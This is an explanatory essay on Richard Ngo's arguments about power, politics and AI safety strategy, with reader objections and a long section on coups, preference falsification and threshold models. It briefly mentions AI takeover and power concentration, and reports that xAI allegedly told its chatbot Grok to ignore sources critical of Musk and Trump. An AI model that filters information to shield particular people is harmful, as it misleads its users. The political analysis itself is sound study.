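# Richard Ngo on power, politics and AI strategy

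## Why Ngo says AI safety needs political and social theory

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher who writes about how people win, hold and lose power, and what that means for efforts to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. He argues that the AI safety community (the researchers, advocates and funders behind those efforts) plans its strategy without a good account of politics. Much of the community developed alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Ngo thinks members of the AI safety community now influence governments and large companies, and could do serious harm if they misunderstand the society they are trying to steer.

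Ngo came to the subject from inside the AI industry. He was a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind and designed a widely used course on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people (Filan 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). He spent some time on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, according to the interview notice *I'm interviewing prolific AI safety researcher Richard Ngo*. In 2021 he moved to OpenAI to work on forecasting and on AI governance, the study and practice of steering AI through laws, institutions, company rules and agreements. He resigned in November 2024. He told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world, Transformer reported in *Yet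 another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He is now independent and studies how small agents combine into larger ones, according to MATS's profile *Richard Ngo*.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Ngo later told a reader that this episode did more than any other to shake him out of complacency and turn him towards politics. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was probably the next biggest influence, as it amazed Ngo that $44 billion could buy so much power.

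Four texts carry most of his argument:

- *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), on why the AI safety community provokes resistance.
- *Power Lies Trembling* (22 February 2025), a review of three books, on coups and hidden opinions.
- *Elite Coordination via the Consensus of Power* (2025), on how powerful people act in step without a leader.
- *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (27 March 2025), the transcript of a talk he gave at the conference EA Global Boston in late 2024.

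A reader of the elite coordination essay objected that scholars in the humanities had covered its topic long ago. Ngo agreed that he had little background in the humanities and had not searched far, but replied that he wanted concepts that draw on game theory. His essays rely heavily on three such concepts, and one example can introduce them all.

Suppose two friends lose each other in a large railway station and both their phones are dead. Each would happily wait under the clock or by the ticket office, as long as the other goes there too. This is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to choose. If meeting is worth 1 to each friend and missing each other is worth 0, meeting at either place is a stable outcome, since neither friend gains by going elsewhere alone. The scores give no reason to prefer one place, but if everyone in town meets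 under the clock, the friends will probably go there. The clock is then a Schelling point (after the economist Thomas Schelling), the option people converge on without agreement because each expects the others to choose it. Now suppose a loudspeaker announcement sends lost travellers to the ticket office. The instruction becomes common knowledge, because each friend hears it, knows that the other heard it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If a guard instead whispered it to each friend separately, it would help much less, because neither would know that the other had heard it.

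Steven Pinker's 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, as summarised by New Books Network, lists both driving on the right and uniting behind a political leader as choices that need common knowledge. Ngo uses the idea to explain coups, in which officers mostly want to join whichever side they expect to win.

### A community that looks as if it wants power

The 2024 post relies on a cruder observation about how outsiders judge people who are gaining influence, and uses none of this game theory. Ngo calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. AI safety people raise a lot of money, seek influence inside governments and companies, try to control which values AI systems learn, and favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants. They also argue for keeping some research and models private,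 and recruit students, including some in high school. Ngo says everyone has to do some of this to get anything done, but he thinks the AI safety community does more of it than most advocacy groups, partly because it reasons backwards from the outcomes it wants, and power helps with nearly any outcome. The community also feels unusual urgency, doubts that the rest of the world will act in time, and focuses on elites.

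Outsiders cannot check motives. For a long time, someone gathering power to save the world behaves much like someone gathering it for themselves, so a sensible onlooker gives little weight to stated motives and watches the balance of power. Ngo's examples of the backlash are criticism of billionaire funding and of companies that withhold their models, conspiratorial journalism, AI ethics researchers asking "whose values" AI will follow, and an accelerationist movement that wants faster AI progress and rallied around open-source AI.

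Readers on LessWrong, a forum where the AI safety community does much of its arguing, debated Ngo's argument using the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. MIRI had discussed building a safe AI just strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Several readers thought it badly unfair to describe this as planning to take over the world. Ngo answered that the dispute missed his point, because a promise to use great power only for good does little to reassure the people who would be subject to it.

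His comparison with other movements is weaker. When one reader asked whether the community seeks power more than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, Ngo offered no measurement. He pointed out that he had written "most other" groups, and added rapid growth to his list of distinguishing features. In another exchange, a reader argued that accelerationists would have clashed with AI safety people anyway, since they want the fastest possible progress. Ngo replied that scattered anonymous Twitter accounts had become an organised political force largely because they had gained an enemy. He cited accelerationists using flags to dare the government to come and take their computer chips, and libertarians he knew who had moved towards accelerationism because of SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI law. These are anecdotes, but they bear more directly on how the movement became organised than the reader's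 point about ideology does.

Ngo expects the resistance to get stronger. He wrote that there had been few fights over control of AI because few people believed that it was an important kind of power. Once people do believe it, those who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in. The community's early successes are therefore a poor guide to how it will do later, when the stakes are higher and its opponents are better.

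Ngo proposed two remedies. The first is legitimacy, which means informing the public and designing mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated, even in a world with AGI. The second is competence. Ngo expects decision-makers to come to worry about AI as the evidence mounts, so he considers their ability to respond sensibly under stress and confusion more important than whether they worry today. He later added a warning that he thought might matter most in practice. People who believe it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will try to control everyone who could spoil the plan. This provokes resistance, which makes them more anxious and leads them to seek more control.

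A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the post a score of zero for lasting value. In the reviewer's opinion, American politics will polarise any issue that becomes prominent enough unless the electoral system changes, and tact won't prevent it. This is a problem for the legitimacy remedy, because informing the public makes the issue more prominent. The objection does little to weaken the advice about competence, which is arguably more valuable in a polarised country, where the next government may come from the other side.

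The sharpest objection was that Ngo worked for OpenAI when he wrote the post and did not at first mention it. One reader compared him to a tobacco company employee advising health campaigners, whose advice might be good but whose audience should know who employs him. Another wrote that OpenAI was trying to gain more power than any group in history, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from getting it.

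Ngo added a disclaimer and accepted that employees may filter out ideas that could get them into trouble. He also added a note that companies trying to build AGI are strongly power-seeking too, but that people already know this and distrust them for it. The reader thanked him but still thought the note understated how unusual OpenAI was, which seems right. The disclaimer settles the conflict of interest, but it doesn't address what happens if the AI safety community holds back and the companies do not. Anyone deciding whether to follow Ngo's advice, which is about the downsides of seeking power, needs to know that too.

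### Three waves, and what changes at scale

In the Boston talk, Ngo placed the same worry within a history of the movement. He calls its first wave orientation and dates it, "a little arbitrarily", to 2005–2013. During this wave, people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and on blogs such as LessWrong developed a picture of the world. They had to be willing to question what others took for granted and to judge actions by their results, as consequentialists do. In the next wave, mobilization, the funder Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation, OpenAI opened, and DeepMind formed an AGI safety team. This required skill at execution and a taste for long shots. It also required deontology, meaning firm rules such as not lying, because people who are scaling up an organisation often have small reasons to deceive. To show what happens without such rules, Ngo cites FTX, the cryptocurrency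 exchange run by a major EA donor, which collapsed in 2022 amid fraud.

The third wave is action at scale. By the time of the talk, ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, governments were holding safety summits and setting up AI safety institutes, and the movement's successes and failures were national news. Ngo thinks people now need adaptability, because the world responds to them while they act. He also thinks they need virtue ethics, the cultivation of good character, because politics has few clear rules and a person can follow them all and still behave badly. Others will cooperate with people they believe are doing the right things for the right reasons.

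They also need to give up what Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving, which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few huge successes make up for the rest. This stops working when projects can also do great harm. Suppose each project costs 1 unit and has a 1% chance of producing a benefit of 1,000. The average benefit is 10, so each project is worth 9 after costs, and a funder should back as many as possible. The worst case is a wasted unit, as when a startup goes bust. But if each project also has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, as a badly designed AI law might, the huge gains and losses cancel, and the average project is worth minus 1. A funder who looks only at how big the effect could be will rate the two kinds of project equally.

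Ngo uses environmentalism as a cautionary tale. He told the audience that environmentalists "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power. He also blamed them for holding up clean energy through environmental review, opposing geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and blocking golden rice, which is engineered to supply vitamin A. He credited them with funding for solar power, and he advised listeners to discount his claims by about a fifth.

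Many readers thought Ngo had overstated environmentalists' role in causing climate change. On LessWrong, Noosphere89 pointed out that coal, oil and gas companies were already causing it. Replies on the EA Forum were harsher. One reader there, who is publicly critical of mainstream environmentalism, still found the account too extreme to take seriously. The same reader noted that the "Environmental Protection Act" Ngo had named does not exist (he meant the National Environmental Policy Act) and that he had left out cleaner air and water. Another reader noted that nuclear plants are expensive and slow to pay for themselves regardless of protests. Ngo admitted that using "caused" without qualification had been sloppy. He said he had been polemical partly on purpose, because people treat each failure as an unlucky accident and miss the pattern, but he came to think that pushing the point so hard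 in a talk about AI was "a bit of an own goal".

The example works without the exaggeration. A popular, well-meaning movement did obstruct a major source of low-carbon power, and a movement worried about AI could make mistakes of the same kind. Ngo listed some candidates:

- speeding up AI development;
- stalling research into how models work by restricting open-source AI;
- centralising control over AI, and so preparing the ground for a takeover;
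- writing rules that get in the way of safety techniques, or so much bureaucracy that Europe drops out of the field;
- worsening relations between the United States and China.

It is unclear whether the example supports virtue ethics. Raemon replied on LessWrong that "be virtuous" does not tell anyone what to do, and that environmentalists had lacked particular virtues, not virtue ethics in general. Noosphere89 thought they should have been more consequentialist. That is hard to dispute on nuclear power, because someone who cared only about total emissions would have wanted the reactors. Ngo's example of failure at scale therefore seems to involve a lack of first-wave, consequentialist thinking at least as much as a lack of third-wave virtue.

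### Anarchy or concentration of power

Ngo most wanted "sociopolitical thinking" from the community, his name for broad, historically grounded reasoning about the forces that move societies. He complained that EA people think hard about the distant future but oddly little about the next twenty years of politics. He offered two models, Francis Fukuyama on the end of history and Dominic Cummings, the British political strategist, on Brexit. He said they may have been wrong, but they were looking for deeper causes than everyone else. He then tried this kind of reasoning himself, and told the audience not to believe the result and to come up with something better.

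In Ngo's model, technology raises the returns to talent while bureaucracy grows. A good engineer at Google can change a product for a billion people in a day, and the best entrepreneurs make fortunes that were impossible in earlier markets. Ngo showed that government spending was rising, as was the number of pages of regulation added each year. If that number grows linearly and no pages are repealed, the total grows with the square of time. He argued that officials organise their work so that no individual takes the blame, which leaves nobody in a position to call a halt.

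The evidence on the slides did not hold up well. Ngo marked his graph of government employees as incorrect when he published the transcript. The reader denkenberger asked why the graph of spending, which seemed to reach about half of GDP, differed so much from another measure of US spending. Ngo said that one graph probably included state governments and the other only the federal government, but that this would not explain the whole gap, and he promised to look into it. Ngo also claimed that regulation explains why the American economy outgrew Europe's, but an EA Forum reader argued that population growth accounts for most of the difference. Between 2000 and 2022 the US economy grew by 55% and the EU's by 35%, while the American population grew by about 20% and Europe's by about 5%. With Europe's population growth, the US economy would have grown by 36%. Another reader doubted a graph in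 which an extra IQ point raises younger Americans' earnings about twice as much as it raised an older cohort's. People who stay longer in education earn little at first and then catch up quickly, which could produce the same pattern even if lifetime returns had not changed.

These errors weaken the model as an account of recent history, but they matter less for Ngo's purpose, which is to sort people's fears about AI. Someone who worries about individuals becoming too powerful will see AI risk as anarchy, in which a handful of terrorists with a capable model could build a biological weapon that once required the world's best biologists. The natural answer is central control. Someone who worries about bureaucracy will instead fear concentration of power, with a few officials, companies or AIs shaping how a whole country thinks, and the natural answer to that is decentralisation and openness.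 Ngo assigned the fear of anarchy to Democrats and East Coast elites, and the fear of concentration to Republicans, West Coast elites and Musk. He expected nearly everyone to become an AI safety person as the technology improved. The danger would then be that nobody could tell which half of them were making things worse.

Ngo proposed the US Constitution as a bridge between the two camps, since its framers had to guard against both dangers. He thought the rules for AI would need checks and balances that both camps can trust, with stronger ones as AI becomes more important, and that an agency with a veto over new AI systems would not be enough. He also suggested governing *with* AI, for instance by using it to give a neutral opinion in a political conflict, but admitted that he did not know what this would look like in practice. Others have since taken up the problem, including Rose Hadshar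 and Nora Ammann in Forethought's *Checks, balances, and power concentration*. Hadshar has argued elsewhere that existing checks evolved over centuries for people working at human speed, and may not carry over to governments or firms with vast AI workforces. If so, copying the Constitution's structure would not be enough.

Readers on the EA Forum criticised the party labels most. They pointed out that the American left has campaigned for years against the power of technology companies, including through antitrust law. Ngo granted this for corporate power, but maintained that political insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. He said that the government insiders he talked to were the people most drawn to the anarchy view. When one reader mentioned left-wing distrust of AI companies, another commenter answered that AI art decentralises power, since anyone can now make pictures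 in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. A further reply pointed out that OpenAI could switch the feature off whenever it liked. The commenter was talking about how many people can use a tool, while the reply was about how many control it, and a fear of concentrated power is mostly about control.

Some readers suspected Ngo of adopting right-wing talking points to win favour. He said the simpler explanation was that he is right-wing, "in the MAGA sense not just the libertarian sense".

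Ngo had said that Musk wanted his company xAI to build a "maximally truth-seeking AI" and decentralise control over information. On LessWrong, the commenter Isopropylpod called this naive and linked to news reports that xAI had instructed its chatbot, Grok, to disregard sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed a new employee. Ngo objected that the reports did not show Musk had ordered it. Another commenter, habryka, also thought the case was ambiguous, but offered to bet at even odds that Musk would openly endorse censoring his critics within a year. Ngo then conceded the larger point, that he had blurred a group's stated platform with its real aims. He wrote that a more accurate summary would be that you favour decentralisation until you are in a position to centralise power yourself, though he thought part of Musk sincerely believed in the principle.

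This concession weakens the model more than the bad graphs do. If people defend decentralisation mainly while they are out of power, then the split between the camps reflects who holds office as much as what anyone fears, and it could reverse after an election. A constitutional bargain would still be worth having, perhaps more so, but its designers could not count on either party to keep defending its half of the bargain.

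Some readers objected that cooperation may not be enough. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* suggested getting better at winning power struggles as a further remedy. Noosphere89 made a fuller case in reply to the talk, arguing that the AI safety community may have to restrict open-source models or centralise development to keep people alive, and should be ready to win that fight. Ngo's patience depends on the community gaining allies in time. He described experts, and then the US government, coming to share its worries with "metronomic predictability". Noosphere89 thought the wider world might not weigh in before AI began rapidly improving itself, and that institutions could not be relied on to keep up after that. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how opinion changes, and Ngo's description of predictable change is hard to square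 with his own account in *Power Lies Trembling*, where support for a regime or a cause can look solid for years and then flip almost at once.

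## Why power can collapse suddenly: coups, hidden opinions and tipping points

Two of the three books Ngo reviews in *Power Lies Trembling* help explain why support can vanish suddenly: Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), about military coups, and Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), about opinions people keep to themselves. Ngo connects these two with a simple mathematical model. He uses the third, by the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, to ask how an individual should act when everyone is trying to predict everyone else.

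### Three theories of coups

Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, wanted to know why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. Before him, scholars mostly thought of coups as either battles or elections. If a coup is a battle, the side with more force, speed and secrecy wins, so plotters should seize targets of military value. These include radio stations, which let them direct their own troops and cut off the government's. If a coup is an election, people join the side they prefer, so a hated ruler would fall quickly, and plotters should use the radio to explain why they would govern better.

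Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game. Officers mostly want to be on the winning side, since backing the loser can get them and their soldiers killed. They also fear splitting the army. In Democracy Paradox's podcast interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh described officers who preferred one side but backed the other, which was starting to win, to avoid a civil war. A very unpopular dictator can therefore survive, because officers have a reason to stay loyal as long as they expect the others to.

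The theory also predicts that plotters will seize parliaments and palaces, which may have little military value but show everyone that the plotters are strong enough to hold them. It predicts that they will announce on the radio that they have already won, or that nobody can stop them. Singh says plotters usually do this, and he calls it "making a fact", which means creating common knowledge that makes itself true. The claim can work even if no officer believes it. An officer who recognises it as a bluff may still expect colleagues to fall for it, and then the safe choice is to go along.

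Even specialists find the election theory tempting. The reviewer in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most people there strongly rejected military rule. Singh cited Mali as a counterexample, and the reviewer accepted that such surveys are a poor guide to whether people will support a coup when it happens.

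### Two coups in Ghana and one in Moscow

Plotters can also use a meeting to make a coup look widely supported. A few people speak confidently in favour, and then someone asks whether anyone objects. Few officers want to object first. Once everyone has heard the silence, it is very hard to rally opposition, even if nearly everyone in the room disliked the plan.

In Ghana in 1978, almost all the senior military leaders wanted to remove the president, Ignatius Acheampong. They could not find out that they agreed, because a meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent a general a letter criticising the military command structure. The letter did little to change what the leaders wanted, but the general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, where they discovered their agreement. The meetings ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office.

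Jerry Rawlings, a junior Ghanaian officer who became president, carried out a successful coup with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. Ngo, following Singh, attributes much of his success to the government looking weak when it broadcast warnings about Rawlings and begged people not to help him. A soldier who hears such warnings and many rumours can't tell how many others have joined. Standing aside is the easiest choice, and each soldier who does so makes the coup look stronger.

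The Soviet coup of August 1991 had the opposite problem. The plotters included nearly all the senior members of the government, but they let Boris Yeltsin reach the Russian parliament. He gave speeches there while his allies spread rumours that the coup was falling apart. The plotters had the building surrounded, but according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), they came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled the assault at the last moment.

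Ngo concludes from this that rank and firepower are no substitute for controlling information. He also concedes that the three theories probably complement each other, because Yeltsin could not have played the coordination game if the plotters had caught him at the start.

### What Singh's evidence supports

Singh assembled a database of coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that it contains 471 attempts, of which 238 succeeded. Singh also spent a year in Ghana, interviewed people on both sides of its coups for hundreds of hours, and studied seven attempts there in detail.

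Singh's main statistical evidence is that coups succeed more often when higher-ranking officers lead them. Hale's *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (2018) gives Singh's success rates as almost 70% for coups led by generals, just over 40% for those led by majors and colonels, and under 30% for those led by lower ranks. Singh's explanation is that generals can more easily convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. Albrecht and his co-authors found a similar gap in their own data, which run to 2017. Plotters who belonged to the political elite, whatever their rank, succeeded in 76.4% of attempts, and those outside it in 29%.

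The gap is large, but it has other possible explanations. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that senior officers may simply have more hard power. Singh has a partial answer, because majors and colonels run the fighting units yet do worse than generals. But a general can order a colonel to act, and the colonel may obey out of habit without thinking about who will win.

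A more serious problem is that plotters choose when to strike. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they move as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so success rates measure how much risk plotters will accept. If junior officers accept worse odds than generals do, they will fail more often even if rank gives no advantage in shaping expectations.

The case studies have gaps as well. Orbach, a historian of military conspiracies, complains that seven of Singh's eight cases come from one country and that the database starts in 1950. He uses two earlier coup attempts to argue that ideology matters more than Singh allows. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers began to favour them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial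 Guard himself. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators told fellow officers that the whole army had joined them, but nobody believed this once it emerged that Hitler had survived their bomb.

Both cases seem to fit the idea that officers act on what they expect their colleagues to do. They fit less well with Singh's claim that ideology is unimportant, since ideology explains why one announcement by the emperor outweighed everything the rebels had done. Officers' expectations depend partly on what they think their colleagues believe in.

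Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is harder for Singh's argument to explain. The rebels seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as he would have recommended. President Erdoğan responded through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer decide a coup's outcome in a country with many channels. *Turkey* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, attributes the government's success partly to its control over conventional and social media. This suggests that information still mattered but that the rebels controlled too little of it.

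The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes Singh's defence that the quality of the message matters as well as who controls the transmitter. He blames a garbled message for the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela. But anyone can call a message bad after a coup has failed. The review also cites Ghana in 1967, where Singh says the plotters' messaging nearly brought them success, although loyal mid-level officers ended the coup by arresting the plotters.

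Ngo admits that Singh offers few predictions in advance, and tries to supply one. He predicts that radio will remain important for coups in developing countries, even where most people get their news elsewhere, because having a few fixed channels makes it easier for everyone to know what everyone else has heard. A LessWrong reader replied that official government channels are also few, even on the internet. Another imagined a coup that depended on which side first got an aide to change the password to the president's Twitter account.

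### Opinions people hide

Kuran's book extends the idea from soldiers to everyone else. People often express views they don't hold, because they want to fit in or fear punishment. Kuran calls this preference falsification. It can keep a policy in place long after most people have privately turned against it, because each opponent believes they are nearly alone. In a preference cascade, a few people speak out, others learn that they aren't alone and join in, and this encourages still more people to do the same.

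Kuran's most detailed example is race in the United States. He argues that slavery and segregation both lasted long after white opinion had turned against them, because white Americans did not know that others had changed their minds too. He cites a study from the 1970s in which 18% of white Americans favoured segregation, but 47% believed that most white people did. During the 1960s, policy moved very quickly from government-backed discrimination against black people to a ban on racial discrimination, and then to programmes that favoured black people.

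Kuran thinks this last step replaced one kind of falsification with another. In 1995, he claimed that most white Americans opposed such programmes but kept quiet for fear of being called racist. Ngo suggests this silence lasted until the sudden rise of MAGA.

The survey shows that people can be badly wrong about what others think. It is weaker evidence that this error kept segregation going, since the study came after the main civil rights laws. If some respondents were embarrassed to tell an interviewer they favoured segregation, the true figure was also higher than 18%, and the people who guessed high were less mistaken than they seem. Some people may also change their minds while public opinion is flipping, and an observer who sees only the before and after cannot tell them apart from people who had been hiding their views all along.

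### The threshold model

Ngo uses a threshold model, a type of model the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in 1978, to show how a cascade works. Each person's threshold is the share of people who must already be acting before they will join. Someone with a threshold of zero will protest alone, and someone with a threshold of 30% will wait until 30% of people are protesting. Ngo takes his graphs from a blog post by Eric Neyman.

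Let *x* be the share of people acting now, and let F(*x*) be the share who are willing to act when they see *x*. Next period's share is then F(*x*). In Ngo's example, 35% of people wear face masks, and about 50% would be willing to wear one if they knew this. More people put masks on, and the share keeps rising until it reaches an equilibrium, where F(*x*) = *x*. On a graph, this is a point where the curve F crosses the diagonal line.

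Whether an equilibrium lasts depends on how steep the curve is there. If the slope is 0.5, ten extra protesters this week mean five extra next week, and support soon returns to equilibrium. If the slope is 2, ten extra protesters become twenty and then forty. So an equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal with a slope below 1. If the slope is above 1, the equilibrium is a tipping point, above which support keeps growing by itself and below which it keeps shrinking.

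As an invented example, suppose F(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, an S-shaped curve that meets the diagonal at 0, 50% and 100%. The slope is 0 at both ends, so they are stable, and 1.5 in the middle, so 50% is the tipping point. A movement that starts with 45% support dies out because it is just below the tipping point.

Now suppose someone makes a good argument, so everyone needs five percentage points less encouragement from others. The curve becomes F(*x* + 0.05), with anything above 100% counting as 100%. The tipping point falls to about 34.5%. The movement with 45% support now wins, but one with 10% still fails and settles at about 1%.

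| Round | Before the argument, starting at 45% | After it, starting at 45% | After it, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 43% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 39% | 57% | 3% |
| 3 | 34% | 68% | 2% |
| 4 | 26% | 82% | 1% |
| 5 | 17% | 96% | 1% |
| 6 | 8% | 100% | 1% |

The same small change can therefore determine whether one movement wins but have almost no effect on another. If the argument is worth ten points instead of five, support no longer settles at a low level, and even a movement that starts with no supporters eventually wins. Support takes 30 rounds to reach 25% and only eight more to reach 100%. In round 20, support is at 14% and rising by about half a point per round, so an onlooker would probably expect slow progress to continue.

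Ngo thinks coups have a curve like this one, but steeper in the middle. The pressure to be on the winning side is so strong that an outcome is stable only if everyone supports the same side.

LessWrong's moderators added the essay to the site's curated list. The moderator who announced this liked the graphs and the teaching, but had seen the basic model explained in several other places. Another reader also found it mostly familiar. Ngo had presented the essay as a review and did not claim to have invented the model.

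### Where the model breaks down

Ngo lists four limits of threshold models. First, they allow only support and opposition, although most people stay uncommitted on most issues, especially during a coup. Adding a third option can make opinion cycle without settling. Second, the models leave out how strongly people support something. Third, they leave out history, so a movement that has grown for a year behaves just like one that has shrunk to the same size. Fourth, they treat everyone alike, although people respond mostly to those around them.

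This last limit is probably the most serious one for coups. Capozza also models coups as a coordination problem among elites, but in his model a participant's weight comes from arms, command and proximity, and numbers alone add nothing. One more tank commander near the palace may matter more than a thousand more people in the street. The threshold model could allow for this if *x* measured each side's share of power instead of its share of people, but then someone would have to work out how much power each person has.

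A further assumption is that joining becomes more attractive as others join. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Absolute power can be a terrible weakness*, uses Russell Hardin's work to show how a government can prevent this. When protesting carries little risk, people who want change will join if enough others do. But a government can make punishment so harsh that each person is better off staying home whatever the others do, even though they would all be better off if everyone marched. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hardin's example is the French government's slaughter of the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government of 1871. No number of other protesters would make it worthwhile for people in this position to join, so learning that they all secretly agree will not start a cascade.

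Farrell adds that if a ruler breaks his promises to those who give in, submission no longer keeps them safe, and resisting together may become the better choice again. He thought this was happening in the United States in 2025, when law firms that had made deals with the Trump administration found that they were committed to more than they had expected.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) gives some evidence on how participation relates to success. It covers 839 cases from 1950 to 2021, each a year in which a country had at least one coup attempt. The paper counts a coup as a strong attack if the records describe it as popular, and as a weak one if they describe it as conspiratorial. Strong attacks succeeded in 71 of 82 cases and weak ones in none of 198. In the other 559 cases, coups succeeded a little over half the time.

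This pattern fits the idea that coups win by attracting support, but the labels are crude, and a plot that collapses in its first hour has no time to become popular. The pattern would also appear if coups were already winning for other reasons when people joined them.

The theory that Baker and his colleagues use raises a question about making a fact. In a simple coordination game, a regime that would fall if 40% of officers turned on it could survive or fall, depending on what the officers expect. In global games, a refinement of such models, each officer has slightly different private information about the regime's strength, and this leaves only one outcome.

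An officer on the borderline between joining a coup and staying out cannot tell whether most colleagues have seen more encouraging information or less, so every level of turnout seems equally likely. If the coup needs a share *θ* of officers to succeed, its chance of success therefore seems to be 1 − *θ*. Joining a successful coup brings a benefit *b*, and joining a failed one brings a loss of 1. The officer is indifferent when (1 − *θ*)*b* = *θ*, which gives *θ* = *b*/(1 + *b*). When private information is very precise, coups succeed against regimes at or below this strength and fail against stronger ones. If the benefit equals the loss, the cutoff is 50%, so the coup that needs only 40% of officers succeeds.

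On this account, a broadcast can change the outcome only by changing what officers believe about the regime's strength, or what they stand to gain or lose. A confident one might do that, but it would be less able to create a victory out of nothing than Ngo suggests.

Baker and colleagues cite two laboratory studies of global games. One found only limited support for the theory's predictions. In the other, people's choices often fitted a simpler theory better, in which each person thinks only a few steps ahead about what others will do. These results are a problem for Ngo's picture of officers making endless predictions about each other's predictions. They largely don't undermine the idea of making a fact, because an officer who hears a bluff on the radio needs only one step of reasoning to decide that the others will probably believe it.

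## How individuals and elites shape what everyone expects

Anyone who wants to change a regime or a norm has to predict what other people will do, while those people are trying to predict them. In the last part of *Power Lies Trembling*, Ngo asks how one person should choose in this position. In his essay on elite coordination, he also asks how powerful people come to coordinate when nobody gives them orders.

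### One choice as evidence about others

Philosophers disagree about which consequences a person should consider when making a choice. Under causal decision theory, a person should pick the act that would cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, they should pick the act that would lead them to expect the best outcome if they learned they had done it. Under functional decision theory, they should choose as if they were settling the result of their way of reasoning wherever it occurs, including in people who reason as they do and in accurate predictions of them.

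Ngo argues that the causal theory misleads people about social behaviour. When you use a threshold model to estimate how willing everyone else is to act before you decide what to do, they are making the same estimate about a group that includes you. "You're not just intervening on the curve, you are the curve," he writes. He asks readers to imagine sitting at home, deciding whether to go out and help overthrow a hated ruler. If enough people come out confidently, they will win, and if only a few do, the regime will arrest or kill them. Nobody can see what the others have decided, but if you decide to go, it is more likely that people like you have decided to go too.

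Ordinary cause and effect explains much of what Ngo describes, without a new decision theory. When Yeltsin spoke at the Russian parliament in 1991, he influenced people because they heard him. Ngo also remarks that an argument often matters less for its content than for adding one more visible supporter, and that effect is causal too. Causal reasoning is incomplete only when people's decisions are correlated and they can't observe each other, and how much it leaves out depends on the strength of the correlation.

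In an invented example, a revolt succeeds if more than half of a large city marches. Success is worth 10 to every resident, including those who stay home, and marching lowers a resident's payoff by 1. One marcher will almost never change the result, so under causal decision theory each resident should stay home.

Now suppose a resident has no idea how many will march, considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, and treats their own choice as a random sample of one. If they march, their estimate of the chance of success becomes 1 − 0.5² = 75%. If they stay home, it becomes 25%. This 50-point difference is worth 5, far more than the cost, so marching is the better choice under evidential decision theory. But if they already know what 98 similar residents have decided, exactly half of whom are marching, their own choice is only the 99th piece of data. Their estimate will be 54% if they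 march and 46% if they don't. That difference is worth about 0.8, less than the cost, so staying home is now the better choice under both theories.

The two theories Ngo recommends can also conflict. Under functional decision theory, you count only the people whose reasoning matches yours, and they may be a small part of a frightened crowd. If others march because they are drunk or because a friend dragged them along, your careful decision has little to do with theirs.

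Ngo's case is stronger when people use someone's character to predict what they will do. Causal decision theory can recommend becoming known as someone who will turn up. But on the dangerous night it may recommend backing out, because the others have already made their predictions and backing out can't change them. People who know that someone reasons this way will not rely on them.

### The pragmatist and the two knights

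Ngo compares three characters, two of them from *Fear and Trembling*, Kierkegaard's 1843 book about the biblical story of Abraham. God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son, and Abraham prepares to obey while believing that everything will turn out well.

- **The pragmatist** works out whether believing in a cause would pay, and believes if it would. This takes real political skill, but Ngo thinks it reaches a ceiling because other people watch a person's reasons as well as their actions. They notice the pragmatist's voice, expression and changes of position, and conclude that the pragmatist will leave when the sums change.
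- **The knight of resignation** accepts the worst outcome in advance and fights as if there were nothing left to lose. Others can rely on this person more. But someone who refuses to think about success will find it hard to plan for it, or to inspire anyone else.
- **The knight of faith** also looks directly at the worst outcome and sees no way that faith could prevent it, but believes in success anyway. Ngo's examples are Washington giving up the presidency after two terms, Churchill holding out against Nazi Germany, Gandhi committing himself to non-violence, and Alexei Navalny returning to Russia.

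A person who would fight alone has a threshold of zero, which affects the calculations of everyone around them. If this is common knowledge, the next most willing person knows in advance that they won't be fighting alone. Ngo calls a person with a threshold of zero an immutable fixed point that others have to navigate around.

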